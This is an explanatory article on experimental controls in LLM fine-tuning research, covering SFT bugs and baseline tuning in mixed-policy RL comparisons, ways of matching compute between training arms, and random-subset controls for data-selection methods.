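To measure each bug's effect, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT on about 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds.

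| SFT code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer corrected | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimizer correction adds 5.1 points by itself and 4.9 after the averaging correction, so the two bugs hardly interact. The averaging correction adds 0.8 points by itself and 0.6 after the optimizer correction, which is close to the variation between seeds and could be partly chance. The training curves do show a separate effect of the averaging bug, with the loss fluctuating more while it was present.

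After both repairs, two separately written programs gave nearly the same score from the same data and settings (last row), which makes a further large bug in either one unlikely. Such a cross-check is useful only if the libraries do not share the suspect code. OpenRLHF and two other popular training libraries, TRL and Llama-Factory, all rely on DeepSpeed, so agreement among them could not have ruled out the optimizer bug.

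Some checks take much less compute than a full run. An experimenter can calculate a batch's gradient all at once and again in four micro-batches, weighting every token equally. The two results should match apart from rounding. Comparing gradient sizes with the memory-saving option on and off would also have exposed the DeepSpeed bug, since the faulty code reported much smaller gradients. Odd behaviour in a baseline also warrants a closer look. The earlier papers used a simplified prompt for Llama-3.1-8B because the model supposedly could not follow the full one, but after correctly implemented SFT it did so without difficulty.

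### Tuning the baseline

Bad settings can weaken a baseline as much as a bug can. The SFT baseline for SRFT, one of the mixed-policy methods, used a learning rate (the size of each update) ten times lower than the other papers used. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it averaged 48.3 on the same six benchmarks, while their own settings gave 53.8. SRFT scored 55.9, so its lead over SFT falls from 7.6 points to 2.1. The two baselines also differed in batch size and in how the learning rate changed during the run, so the 5.5-point gap between them cannot be attributed to the learning rate alone.

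The fairest approach is to give the baseline the same tuning budget as the new method. If a team tries twenty settings for its router, it should try twenty for the standard recipe and choose among them by the same rule, on the same problems outside the test set. Copying settings from an earlier paper also copies its mistakes, as happened when Prefix-RFT, another mixed-policy method, took its SFT baselines directly from the LUFFY paper and inherited their bugs.

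Poor tuning can also hold back the new method. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) compares several of these methods in one codebase and suggests that a low learning rate may have limited a released model, most likely SRFT's. In the paper's own setting, which used only 128 worked solutions, HPT did better with SFT alone than with SFT and RL combined.

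### How the mixed-policy methods compare now

With the bugs corrected, Limozin and colleagues compared the standard recipe with five mixed-policy methods. The recipe was three passes of SFT over the 46,000 problems followed by 500 steps of GRPO. They trained LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves, once each, and took the scores of the other three from the original papers. The Qwen columns give averages over six mathematics benchmarks and over three tests of science and general knowledge, and the Llama column covers five mathematics benchmarks.

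| Method | How it combines SFT and RL | Qwen, maths | Qwen, other | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | – | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | One after the other | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | Adds an expert solution to each group of rollouts | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | Alternates RL with SFT on questions the model fails | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | Adds both losses, with weights that depend on the model's uncertainty | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
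| Prefix-RFT | Lets the model continue from the start of an expert solution | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | Uses SFT if every rollout fails and GRPO otherwise | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

On mathematics with Qwen, the standard recipe leads the best mixed-policy method, SRFT, by 3.8 points. This lead is less reliable than the small variation between seeds suggests. When Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY with its original settings, it scored 3.8 points below its published average of 50.1. If moving a method to another codebase can change its score that much, a lead of the same size over SRFT's published score does not show that the standard recipe is better. On the tests outside mathematics, SRFT leads by 2.6 points.

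The Llama result is much harder to dismiss. The standard recipe leads HPT by 22.2 points, and even SFT alone leads it by 12.4. The scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from runs with the simplified prompt, but LUFFY and ReLIFT did just as badly with the full one. The training curves suggest that LUFFY and ReLIFT did badly because a model that rarely succeeds learns little from RL. After SFT, Llama earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of RL, whereas with LUFFY and ReLIFT it began near zero and never passed 30%.

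The amount of SFT may also matter. The standard recipe makes three passes over 46,000 solutions, for a total of 138,000 demonstrations. LUFFY uses one per question, or 64,000 over its 500 steps, and ReLIFT uses about 9,000. The comparison therefore shows that the standard recipe worked better as a whole, but it doesn't show that separating SFT from RL is better than mixing them when both approaches use the same number of demonstrations.

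Limozin and colleagues also tested whether compute could explain the standard recipe's advantage by cutting RL from 500 steps to 50 and raising its learning rate fivefold. The shorter version averaged 55.6 on mathematics, still 2.4 points above SRFT, and 59.2 on the other tests. They estimate that its training used 3.63 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.65 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.76 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. By the same formula, the 500-step version would use about 14 × 10¹⁹, more than either. The claim that the standard recipe performs better with less compute therefore applies only to the 50-step version compared with LUFFY and ReLIFT, since the paper has no compute estimates for the other three methods.

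In their audit, Limozin and colleagues also assume that ReLIFT and HPT used affected software, because ReLIFT's team has not released its exact SFT configuration and the HPT paper gives few details about its own. The teams behind the five methods do not appear to have published a reply.

The claim that mixed-policy methods beat SFT followed by RL on mathematics no longer has good support, but some other claims for these methods still hold. LUFFY's paper, *Learning to Reason Under Off-Policy Guidance*, reports a lead of more than 6.4 points over earlier RL methods on six mathematics benchmarks, and a bug in the SFT baseline does not affect that comparison. A mixed-policy stage might also help a model that has already had proper SFT. None of the five papers tested this, because each presented its method as a replacement for the two-stage recipe.

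The strength of the standard recipe depends on its SFT data. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested this with a dataset that has about 23 correct solutions per problem. When SFT used one solution per problem, RL alone beat SFT alone on single attempts. When SFT used all of them, SFT followed by RL was best on single attempts, and SFT alone was best when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise better than RL if it has a carefully mixed dataset and the same rollout budget as RL. An experimenter who gives SFT only one solution per problem may therefore be testing a weak version of it, even if the code is correct.

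Another method may also work better than SFT as the first stage. On-policy distillation works like self-distillation, but with a separate, stronger model as the teacher. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) found that on-policy distillation followed by RL gave better final performance than SFT followed by RL, even when the distillation stage raised accuracy only slightly. A new adaptive scheme could therefore beat well-tuned SFT followed by RL and still do worse than a fixed two-stage pipeline with a different first stage.

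## Matching compute

Experimenters give every arm the same budget to rule out extra compute as the source of a gain. But arms with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another, and the choice of unit sometimes changes which arm performs best.

### What each unit leaves unmatched

| Equal number of | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | Prompts and rollouts behind each step, including discarded rollouts |
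| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt, and the cost of each prompt's recipe |
| Rollouts | Their length, and whether the model trains on them or only generates them |
| Tokens | The work on each token (generation, scoring or training), and the size of the model doing it |
| FLOPs (arithmetic operations) | Idle hardware, and how efficiently the chips handle each kind of work |
| Hours | The type and number of chips, and the quality of the software |

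A difference that remains after matching compute can be part of what the method is meant to change. *CERO* (2026) describes a method that decides which prompts get rollouts, and compares it with alternatives at 256,000 training rollouts each, or 32,000 groups of eight. CERO obtained a usable signal from 57.3% of its groups, compared with 52.7% for a version with random selection. The method is designed to get more informative groups from the same number of rollouts, so matching on informative groups would remove the effect under test.

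A claim of "matched budget" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which resource was matched. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) presents a method that leaves the language model unchanged and builds a program of small models and fixed code around it. The paper reports a 27.8-point average lead over RL "at matched budget", but the comparison used equal training data on one benchmark and equal parameter counts on the other. Neither ensures equal compute, so the size of the lead at equal compute is unknown.

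### Counting operations

A language model with *N* parameters uses about 2*N* FLOPs to process one token in a forward pass, with one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Generating a token takes one forward pass. Training on a token takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and uses about 4*N* FLOPs, for a total of about 6*N*.

Suppose every rollout has *L* tokens, and call *N* × *L* FLOPs one unit. For each prompt, GRPO generates *G* rollouts at 2 units each and trains on them at 6 units each:

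cost per prompt = 2*G* + 6*G* = 8*G* units

With eight rollouts, that is 64 units, a quarter of them for generation. Some versions of GRPO also run every rollout through a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it. This adds 2*G* units. Each additional training pass over the same rollouts adds 6*G*.

SFT on an existing solution of the same length takes 6 units. Self-distillation takes about 10 per rollout: 2 to generate it, 2 for the teacher's forward pass and 6 for training. These differences matter for routers such as HPT, which generates its rollouts before it chooses between SFT and RL. If all eight rollouts fail and the question goes to SFT with one written solution, the question uses 16 + 6 = 22 units instead of 64. If 40% of questions take that route, the average is 47.2 units per question, 26% less than for plain GRPO. Matching these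 arms by number of prompts would therefore give the baseline more compute.

The rule is approximate. It ignores the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text, which matters for very long answers. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* should count only those. Rollout length also changes during training, so logging the tokens that each arm generates, scores and trains on is better than assuming a fixed *L*.

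### What it costs to discard uninformative groups

DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces every question whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, shows how far the units can diverge. If the model solves each question with probability *p*, the share of questions it keeps is one minus the chance of a unanimous group:

*q* = 1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

For *p* = 0.1 and *G* = 8, *q* is about 0.57. To fill one place in the batch, the system has to generate rollouts for 1/0.57 ≈ 1.76 questions on average. A comparison with plain GRPO at equal steps therefore hides 1.76 times as many rollouts. The FLOPs rise much less, because the system trains only on the questions it keeps:

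(2 × 1.76 + 6) ÷ 8 ≈ 1.19

The gap depends strongly on difficulty. These figures are for groups of eight at equal steps, relative to plain GRPO:

| Chance of solving the question | Share kept | Rollouts | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.01× | 1.00× |
| 10% | 0.57 | 1.76× | 1.19× |
| 5% | 0.34 | 2.97× | 1.49× |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12.9× | 3.99× |

For plain GRPO, the FLOPs column includes a full training pass on uninformative groups, although they contribute nothing. If the code skips them, plain GRPO's compute falls from 8 units per rollout to 2 + 6*q*, or 5.4 when *p* is 0.1. Dynamic sampling then uses 9.5 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 1.76 times as much compute, the same ratio as for rollouts, instead of 9.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.19 times.

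Skipping these groups is also a useful control, because it removes them without sampling replacements. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports a higher projected final score with this approach than with the usual practice of leaving the groups in the batch. Some of the benefit of dynamic sampling may therefore be available without extra rollouts.

*DAPO* leaves this extra compute out of its main results. Its headline claim is that the full system beat DeepSeek's comparable model on AIME24 in half the update steps, and the table showing an 8-point gain from dynamic sampling doesn't list rollouts or hours. The paper does report that training time hardly changed, which answers the objection for hours but not for rollouts or FLOPs.

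The amount of extra compute depends on *q*. The system used 16 rollouts per question, which wastes fewer questions than 8 would. At *p* = 0.1, dynamic sampling would need 1.23 times the rollouts and 1.06 times the FLOPs. At *p* = 0.98, where the model answers correctly almost every time, the ratios are 3.6 and 1.7. The extra compute therefore tends to grow late in a run, as more questions become easy.

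The control is to train plain GRPO for longer. In the example with *p* = 0.1 and *G* = 8, 100 steps with dynamic sampling correspond to 176 steps of plain GRPO at equal rollouts, or 119 at equal FLOPs. Papers still compare such methods at equal steps. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) trains GRPO, DAPO and its own extension of DAPO for 200 steps each and reports each one's best checkpoint. Using equal steps is reasonable for comparing the extension with DAPO, since both use dynamic sampling, but it gives both more rollouts than GRPO.

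*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports that, before training, Qwen3-1.7B got either none or all of its eight answers right on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems. Dynamic sampling would therefore initially need about 2.06 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO and 1.26 times the FLOPs. The paper's method, TSC, predicts which problems the model will get right on only some attempts and generates rollouts mainly for those. In experiments, DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as TSC to reach the same accuracy.

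Even with equal compute, dynamic sampling and plain GRPO differ in more than one respect. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that discarding groups whose responses all receive the same reward also concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, so the two arms learn from different data.

### Costs outside the training run

TSC avoids discarding rollouts, but before training begins it sorts the problems by how many of eight answers the untrained model gets right, which takes 8 × 37,970 = 303,760 rollouts. The largest training run used 32,000. Generating a rollout takes fewer FLOPs than training on it, but generating these answers still takes 2.4 times as many FLOPs as that whole run. The rollout budgets on Koyluoglu's accuracy curves stop at 32,000, so they can't include the rollouts used for sorting.

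Whether to count the measurement rollouts toward the method's compute depends on how often a developer can reuse the measurements. Over 100 runs with the same model and problems, they average about 3,000 rollouts per run. For a single run, they would take more compute than TSC saves. A developer could also measure fewer problems, since the largest run drew only about 8,000 of them.

Other schemes probe during the run. Pilot-Commit, from *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), generates a few pilot rollouts for each question and uses the rest of the budget on questions with a promising success rate. If it gives 4 pilot rollouts to each of 100 questions and 12 more to each of the 40 that pass, it generates 880 rollouts but trains on only 640, because it doesn't train on the pilots for the other 60 questions. Counting only the training rollouts would omit 27% of those generated.

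Written solutions also take compute to produce if they come from a larger model. Generating a token with a 32-billion-parameter teacher takes about 64 billion FLOPs. Training a 4-billion-parameter student on that token takes 24 billion, so writing the solution takes more compute than two and a half passes of SFT on it. If the solutions already exist, the developer spends no compute on them, but the arm that uses them still benefits from compute that the other arm never had. Scoring a pool of examples to select from it similarly takes compute.

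A simple way to handle this is to report two totals for each arm: the compute used by the training run and the compute used by everything that had to happen first. Readers can then decide how much of the second total they would have to spend again.

### The cost of finding a schedule

Hyperparameter search often uses the most compute. In an extreme case, LLMZero's agents built adaptive schedules stage by stage, and Fang and colleagues report that this search took between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours per task. The stages in the winning schedules account for only 20 to 42% of those hours, and the rest went to abandoned alternatives.

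The winning schedule is the best of many attempts, so comparing it with a single run at default settings would be unfair. Fang and colleagues therefore compare it with the best of several runs with fixed settings, some chosen at random and some from a grid. They describe the total GPU-hours as similar. They also compare it with a general-purpose AI agent that plans its own training runs.

Their per-run figures make it possible to check the match. The table below gives the two rivals' test scores, with GPU-hours in brackets, and the score of the best run LLMZero had finished within the same number of hours. As in the paper, "best" means best on the validation problems.

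| Task | Random search | LLMZero at equal hours | AI agent | LLMZero at equal hours | LLMZero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 39.4 (4,543) | 37.4 | 37.0 (709) | 33.0 | 40.5 (10,013) |
| Scientific papers | 37.6 (5,203) | 42.6 | 40.2 (708) | 39.0 | 42.6 (6,646) |
| General science | 55.8 (4,692) | 58.6 | 56.6 (488) | 54.8 | 58.5 (7,370) |
| Music theory | 74.4 (6,830) | 82.2 | 80.0 (600) | 65.8 | 82.2 (4,159) |

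LLMZero's advantage over random search mostly holds at equal hours. It is ahead on three tasks, and on music theory it needed less than two thirds of random search's total hours. On chemistry, it finished 1.1 points ahead but used more than twice as many hours as random search, and at equal hours it was 2 points behind.

The AI agent, however, outscored LLMZero on all four tasks when each system had used 500 to 700 GPU-hours, although LLMZero had finished only one or two runs by then. The "matched compute budget" in the paper's abstract refers to an equal number of search iterations, and LLMZero leads on every task after eight of them. Fang and colleagues say they do not claim a win at equal GPU-hours. They limited the agent because its calls to a commercial language model cost $3,545 over the four tasks, compared with $48 for LLMZero.

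Even with equal hours, LLMZero also has the advantage of stopping unpromising runs early, which Fang and colleagues estimate saved 40 to 60% of its GPU time. Random search ran every trial to the end. With the same stopping rule, it could have tried more settings in the same time. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of LLMZero's lead comes from adapting the settings and how much from stopping bad runs early.

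The budget to match depends on the claim. If the claim is that a particular schedule trains a model better than fixed settings, each arm should get one full-length run, and the fixed settings should have been searched as thoroughly as the schedule. If the claim is that adaptive search is a good use of hardware, the budget should count all hardware hours, even those spent on failed runs.

### Compute at test time

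A method can also use the same training compute as other methods but more compute when it answers. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) proposes RandOpt, which replaces gradient-based training with random search. RandOpt makes 5,000 copies of a model, adds small random changes to the parameters of each, and tests the copies on 200 training problems. It then keeps the best 50, which answer each test question by majority vote.

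Gan and Isola tried to match total training FLOPs, using the same 2*N* and 4*N* as above. For RandOpt, their formula gives 2 × 5,000 × 200 = 2.0 million units. For PPO, an RL method that trains a second model to predict rewards, their settings give 1.1 million. For GRPO, the result is 13.1 million if the batch size of 1,024 is the number of questions, as the formula specifies, and 1.6 million if it is the number of rollouts. The GRPO formula also omits the compute used to generate the rollouts. It includes a forward pass, a pass through the frozen reference model and a backward pass, which total 8 units per rollout, and adding generation would bring this to 10. The training budgets are therefore only roughly equal.

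The difference at test time is much larger. The main comparison uses 50 answers per question from RandOpt but only one from PPO or GRPO, which the paper acknowledges puts PPO and GRPO at a disadvantage. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 Instruct model scored 85.0% with RandOpt, 69.0% with PPO and 68.5% with GRPO.

Applying voting to the baselines too answers the objection. With 50 answers per question, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies (ES, which improves a model through repeated rounds of random changes) all reached about 79% on the same task after 500 steps. This reduces RandOpt's lead from about 16 points to about 6. The compute is still not exactly matched, since 500 steps is more than the 200 that the paper lists for GRPO.

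Voting also changes the comparison across models and tasks. Gan and Isola report scores for six models on seven tasks, including results for ES with and without voting. RandOpt beats single-answer ES in 27 of the 42 cases, but it beats ES with a 50-answer vote in only 15 and loses in 26.

Another way to equalise test-time compute is to have RandOpt produce only one answer. Gan and Isola trained a single model on answers from the 50 models, using about 2% of the original training compute. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the single model scored 74.9% at 1.5 billion parameters and 84.3% at 3 billion, while single-answer GRPO scored 72.1% and 83.2%. RandOpt's advantage on GSM8K at equal test-time compute is therefore 2.8 and 1.1 points, compared with 4.3 and 3.9 points when the 50 models vote.

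Ordinary adaptive training raises the same problem whenever it makes answers longer. If one arm's answers are five times as long as the other's, generating one answer in the first arm takes as much compute as generating five in the second. The experimenter could then take a majority vote over five answers from the second arm, or set the same token limit for both arms and report accuracy at several limits.

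### Curves instead of endpoints

Even with a perfect match, a comparison at one budget can mislead, because a method that learns fast may also stop improving early. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* addresses this by fitting a curve to each method's score on held-out problems:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ ÷ *C*)ᴮ)

Here *C* is compute, *R*₀ is the starting score, and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the method has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises.

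Two hypothetical methods both start at 30% with *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| 4,000 | 46.0 | 45.0 |
| 16,000 | 48.8 | 54.0 |

Even with compute matched correctly, researchers with a budget of 1,000 hours would recommend the first method, and researchers with 16,000 hours would recommend the second.

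This happened in the study's runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, where small batches looked better early on but fell behind as compute grew. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. The study concludes that data curricula and similar details mainly affect how fast a model learns and have little effect on the ceiling. Its evidence on curricula is mixed, though, because permanently dropping questions that the model solves at least 90% of the time raised the projected ceiling when the team tested that change alone.

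The fitted ceilings are uncertain as well. Three runs of the same recipe gave an error margin of about ±0.02, or 2 percentage points, so a smaller difference between two ceilings means little. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is more than many academic experiments use in total.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses this last problem. It notes that the flattening usually appears far beyond most RL budgets, and tests a simpler law in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both laws fitted the observed data very well. Extrapolating up to twice the compute was highly reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. A small team can therefore plot its arms over the range of compute it can run and perhaps project to double that, but it should not make claims about the ceiling.

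Koyluoglu's comparison shows why it helps to compare methods at more than one compute budget. The untrained model scored 37.5%. With up to 16,000 rollouts, the best uniform-sampling run reached 41.6% and the best TSC run 42.3%, a lead of 0.7 points. Doubling the budget didn't improve uniform sampling but raised TSC to 42.9%, widening the lead to 1.3 points. Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each method and tried ten ways of dividing rollouts between questions and attempts, which makes it less likely that a poor setting held uniform sampling back. But with only two seeds per setting, leads this small could be partly due to chance.

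Each point on such a curve should be a score that a developer could have obtained with that compute budget. Checkpoints from one long run are enough if the learning rate stays constant. If the learning rate falls to zero by the end of the run, each budget needs a separate run, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run will often score lower than a shorter run with its own complete schedule.

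### Hours or FLOPs

The study plots compute in GPU-hours, which makes sense because developers pay for hours, and FLOPs miss much of what determines them. Generation is only a quarter of GRPO's FLOPs but often takes most of the time, because chips produce tokens one after another far less efficiently than they process a finished text. If generation takes 70% of the hours and dynamic sampling generates 1.76 times the rollouts, the hours rise by 53% while the FLOPs rise by 19%. But if the extra rollouts run on chips that would otherwise wait for the longest answers to finish, as *DAPO* suggests, the hours may hardly rise. The FLOPs are the same in both cases, so the runs have to be timed to tell them apart.

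The objection to comparing in hours is that they also depend on the engineering. The same study found that PipelineRL, which keeps generating while the model updates, reached nearly the same ceiling as the usual arrangement in much less time, because the hardware was idle less often. The time saved comes from the software, and many learning rules would benefit from it. If only the adaptive arm ran on such a system, the speedup would be wrongly attributed to the adaptation. Conversely, a new router with unoptimised code would look worse than it needs to.

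Ranking methods by elapsed time can also give a different order from ranking them by GPU-hours. Gan and Isola trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with a smaller version of RandOpt in 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 GPUs, which is about 11 GPU-hours. A method that must make its updates one after another could not have used the same cluster as fully.

FLOPs or rollouts are the better unit for a claim about learning, such as that a router picks the right recipe for each question, because the result should hold on other hardware. Hours are better for a claim that a method saves money or time, provided that all arms use the same chips and equally well-optimised code. Recording rollouts, tokens by type of work, and GPU-hours for every arm takes almost no effort and lets readers make either comparison. If the adaptive arm does better when compute is matched in one unit but worse when it is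 matched in another, the paper should report both results.

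## Controls for data selection and data order

Experimental arms with equal compute can still train on different examples, or on the same examples in a different order. If a method that selects its training data scores higher, the cause may be the individual selections or a feature the selected examples share, such as long answers. Comparing the selected subset with random subsets that share those features can separate these explanations. Testing a claim about order requires a comparison with other orders of the same examples.

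### Building the random subsets

A fair random subset matches the chosen one in four respects.

| Left unmatched | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | More variety, or less repetition of each example |
| Answer tokens | More text to learn from, or a habit of writing longer answers |
| Share of each source | A better mix of datasets |
| Number of updates | Longer or shorter training |

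Two subsets with the same number of examples can get different numbers of updates. Without packing, three passes over 10,000 examples in batches of 128 take about 234 updates, however long the answers are. But some SFT programs pack several examples into each fixed-length sequence, so a subset with twice as many tokens gets about twice as many updates.

The experimenter can match all four by sorting the whole pool into cells by source and answer length, counting the chosen examples in each cell, and drawing the same number from that cell at random. If the method chose 600 mathematics answers of 4,000 to 5,000 tokens and 400 coding answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the control gets 600 random mathematics answers and 400 random coding answers from the same length ranges. With the same training settings, the two runs then have nearly equal tokens and updates. The experimenter should repeat the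 draw several times and train on each subset, because a single draw may be unusually good or bad.

The random draw should include examples that the method also chose, since leaving them out would make the control worse than random whenever the method works. Overlap is a problem only if the method takes most of a cell. If it chose 900 of 1,000 examples, a random 900 would include 810 of them on average, so the two arms could hardly differ. Wider length bands or a larger pool would reduce the overlap.

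Matching also removes any benefit of deliberately choosing longer answers or better sources, so it is worth also training a model on an unmatched random subset. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B models trained on short documents, random long documents and selected long documents. After SFT, they scored 33.20, 33.87 and 35.00% on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts. Without the model trained on random long documents, the whole 1.80-point gain would seem to come from selection, but random long documents already gave 0.67 points. The remaining 1.13 points correspond to about six of the 503 questions. Each score is an average of three evaluation rounds, which doesn't show how much separate training runs would vary.

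### Answer length

Selection methods often change the number of tokens without changing the number of examples. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 worked solutions, which they selected from a pool of 93,000 using several methods. RDS+, GIST and their own method, DeGMatch, select solutions that resemble samples from a target task. RDS+ compares the model's internal representations, and the other two compare gradients.

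| Selection rule | Training tokens per pass (millions) | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| RDS+ | 85.2 | 58.2 |
| GIST | 86.1 | 58.0 |
| DeGMatch | 86.9 | 60.7 |
| Longest solutions | 142.3 | 58.7 |

In mathematics, DeGMatch leads random selection by 5.7 points, but with 44% more tokens. Taking the longest solutions gains 3.7 points, so length could explain part of DeGMatch's lead. DeGMatch also leads RDS+ by 2.5 points and GIST by 2.8, and these comparisons are more informative because both methods' token counts are within about 2% of DeGMatch's. On coding, DeGMatch used only 5% more tokens than random selection and led by about 2 points on both benchmarks, while the longest solutions did worse than random ones. Length therefore doesn't explain all of DeGMatch's advantage. A length-matched random arm would show how much it explains in mathematics.

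A selection score can also depend on length in ways its designers did not intend. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied scores that favour solutions with a high average log probability per token under the model. The first token of a reasoning step is usually hard to predict. Suppose it has a log probability of −6 and every other token has −0.5. The average is then −1.05 for a 10-token step and −0.59 for a 60-token step, so the longer step scores better even if its reasoning is no better. Among 16,000 solutions to 800 problems, all four scores tested favoured solutions with longer steps. Two corrected scores, one that ignores first tokens and one that adjusts for their share of the tokens, improved accuracy by about 6% and 9% on average over the best earlier score. Matching only total answer length would miss this bias, so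 the experimenter should also compare features such as step length between the chosen and random subsets.

Reporting average lengths is useful but doesn't replace a matched arm. *LongForge* (2026) presents training data for long-document questions, with 18,248 tokens per example in its single-question version. Three rival datasets have longer examples by the same token count but give lower scores, so the paper concludes that longer examples did not cause the gain. The figures show that longer examples are not always better, but a moderate length may still work best, or the answers may matter more than the documents. LongForge's answers average 522 tokens, more than those of all but one rival.

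### How selection methods compare with random subsets

Two studies from 2024 established random selection as a serious baseline for SFT. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale: Random Selection is Almost All You Need* (Xia, Yu et al., 2024) tested six methods that score data without help from a stronger model. Each method selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes2.5 (about a million examples) and 10,000 from WildChat (about 440,000 English conversations). The team trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on each selection and on five random draws.

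For Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes2.5, average benchmark scores ranged from 57.0 to 59.3 for the five random draws and from 54.0 to 59.6 for the six methods. No method beat all five draws in all four combinations of model and dataset, although ZIP, which picks data that compresses poorly, beat all five for both models on WildChat. One-sided rank tests gave p-values from 0.30 to 0.92, so none of the methods was significantly better than random selection.

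These p-values are weaker evidence than they look. The tests apparently ranked scores from different benchmarks together. A single model's scores ranged from about 33 to 83, so a two-point improvement would hardly change the ranks. Ranking average scores would avoid this, but comparing one selected run with five random draws cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/6, even if the selected run beats them all. With one selected run, reaching 0.05 would take 19 random draws. With three selected runs and five random draws, the p-value could be as low as 1/56, or about 0.018.

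Xia and colleagues also found length effects. The IFD method tends to select examples whose instruction does little to help the model predict the answer, and the instructions it selected averaged only 42 tokens. When the team grouped similar examples and selected by length within each group, Llama3-8B scored 3.2 points above the average for random selection on OpenHermes2.5 and 2.2 above it on WildChat. For Qwen2-7B, the differences were +0.1 and −0.6. A gain from selecting by length on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

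The other study, *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024), tested four strategies on LLaMA-7B in more than 60 set-ups and found that their ranking depended on the dataset, the number of examples and the benchmark. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, the Cherry strategy did best with 5,000 examples and worst with 10,000 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers. Only one strategy, DEITA, consistently beat random selection on that benchmark.

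Selection was also expensive. For the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, renting hardware cost about $111 to run Cherry and $34 to run DEITA, but only about $16 to fine-tune on the full dataset. Both random and selected subsets often beat the full dataset, which Diddee and Ippolito suggest may be partly because they had not tuned the full-dataset runs. Beating the full dataset is therefore poor evidence for a selection method. They also trained on random samples of the examples that no strategy had selected. These subsets usually did worst, which suggests that the strategies had found some useful data. A control drawn only from unselected examples would therefore be too weak.

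Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, extended the comparison to a pool of 5.8 million examples, most of them from two large collections. Many methods fell below random selection, and four of the seven tested on both pool sizes did worse when choosing from the full pool than from 200,000 examples. RDS+ was the main exception. These are the average scores of Llama 2 7B on seven tasks after training on 326,000 examples:

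| Selection rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random from the whole pool | 44.5 |
| Random, with equal numbers from each source where possible | 47.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |

RDS+ scores 6.4 points higher than the ordinary random subset, but balancing the sources gives 3.0 of those points without scoring any examples. The remaining 3.4 points may still partly reflect the mix of sources, because RDS+ draws from the sources in its own proportions. A random subset with the same proportions would show whether they do. The random scores are averages over three draws, while the RDS+ score comes from one run. On a newer pool with Llama 3.1 8B, balancing made almost no difference (74.6 and 74.7), and RDS+ reached 76.1. When the compute for selection was included, RDS+ was worthwhile only at about 326,000 examples or more.

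More recent work suggests why random selection is hard to beat. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five difficulty scores on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B with three question-answering datasets. Random selection often did as well or better. They grouped the training examples into clusters and measured how much each subset's distribution over clusters differed from the full dataset's. Subsets that differed more tended to give lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size may account for part of this correlation, since larger subsets usually both cover more of the data and train better models.

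Their method of selecting one example from each cluster, regardless of difficulty, is a more direct test. It roughly matched random selection on the three single-topic datasets, where random subsets already cover the data well. On the varied Tülu 3 mixture, it beat all the other methods when the subset was small.

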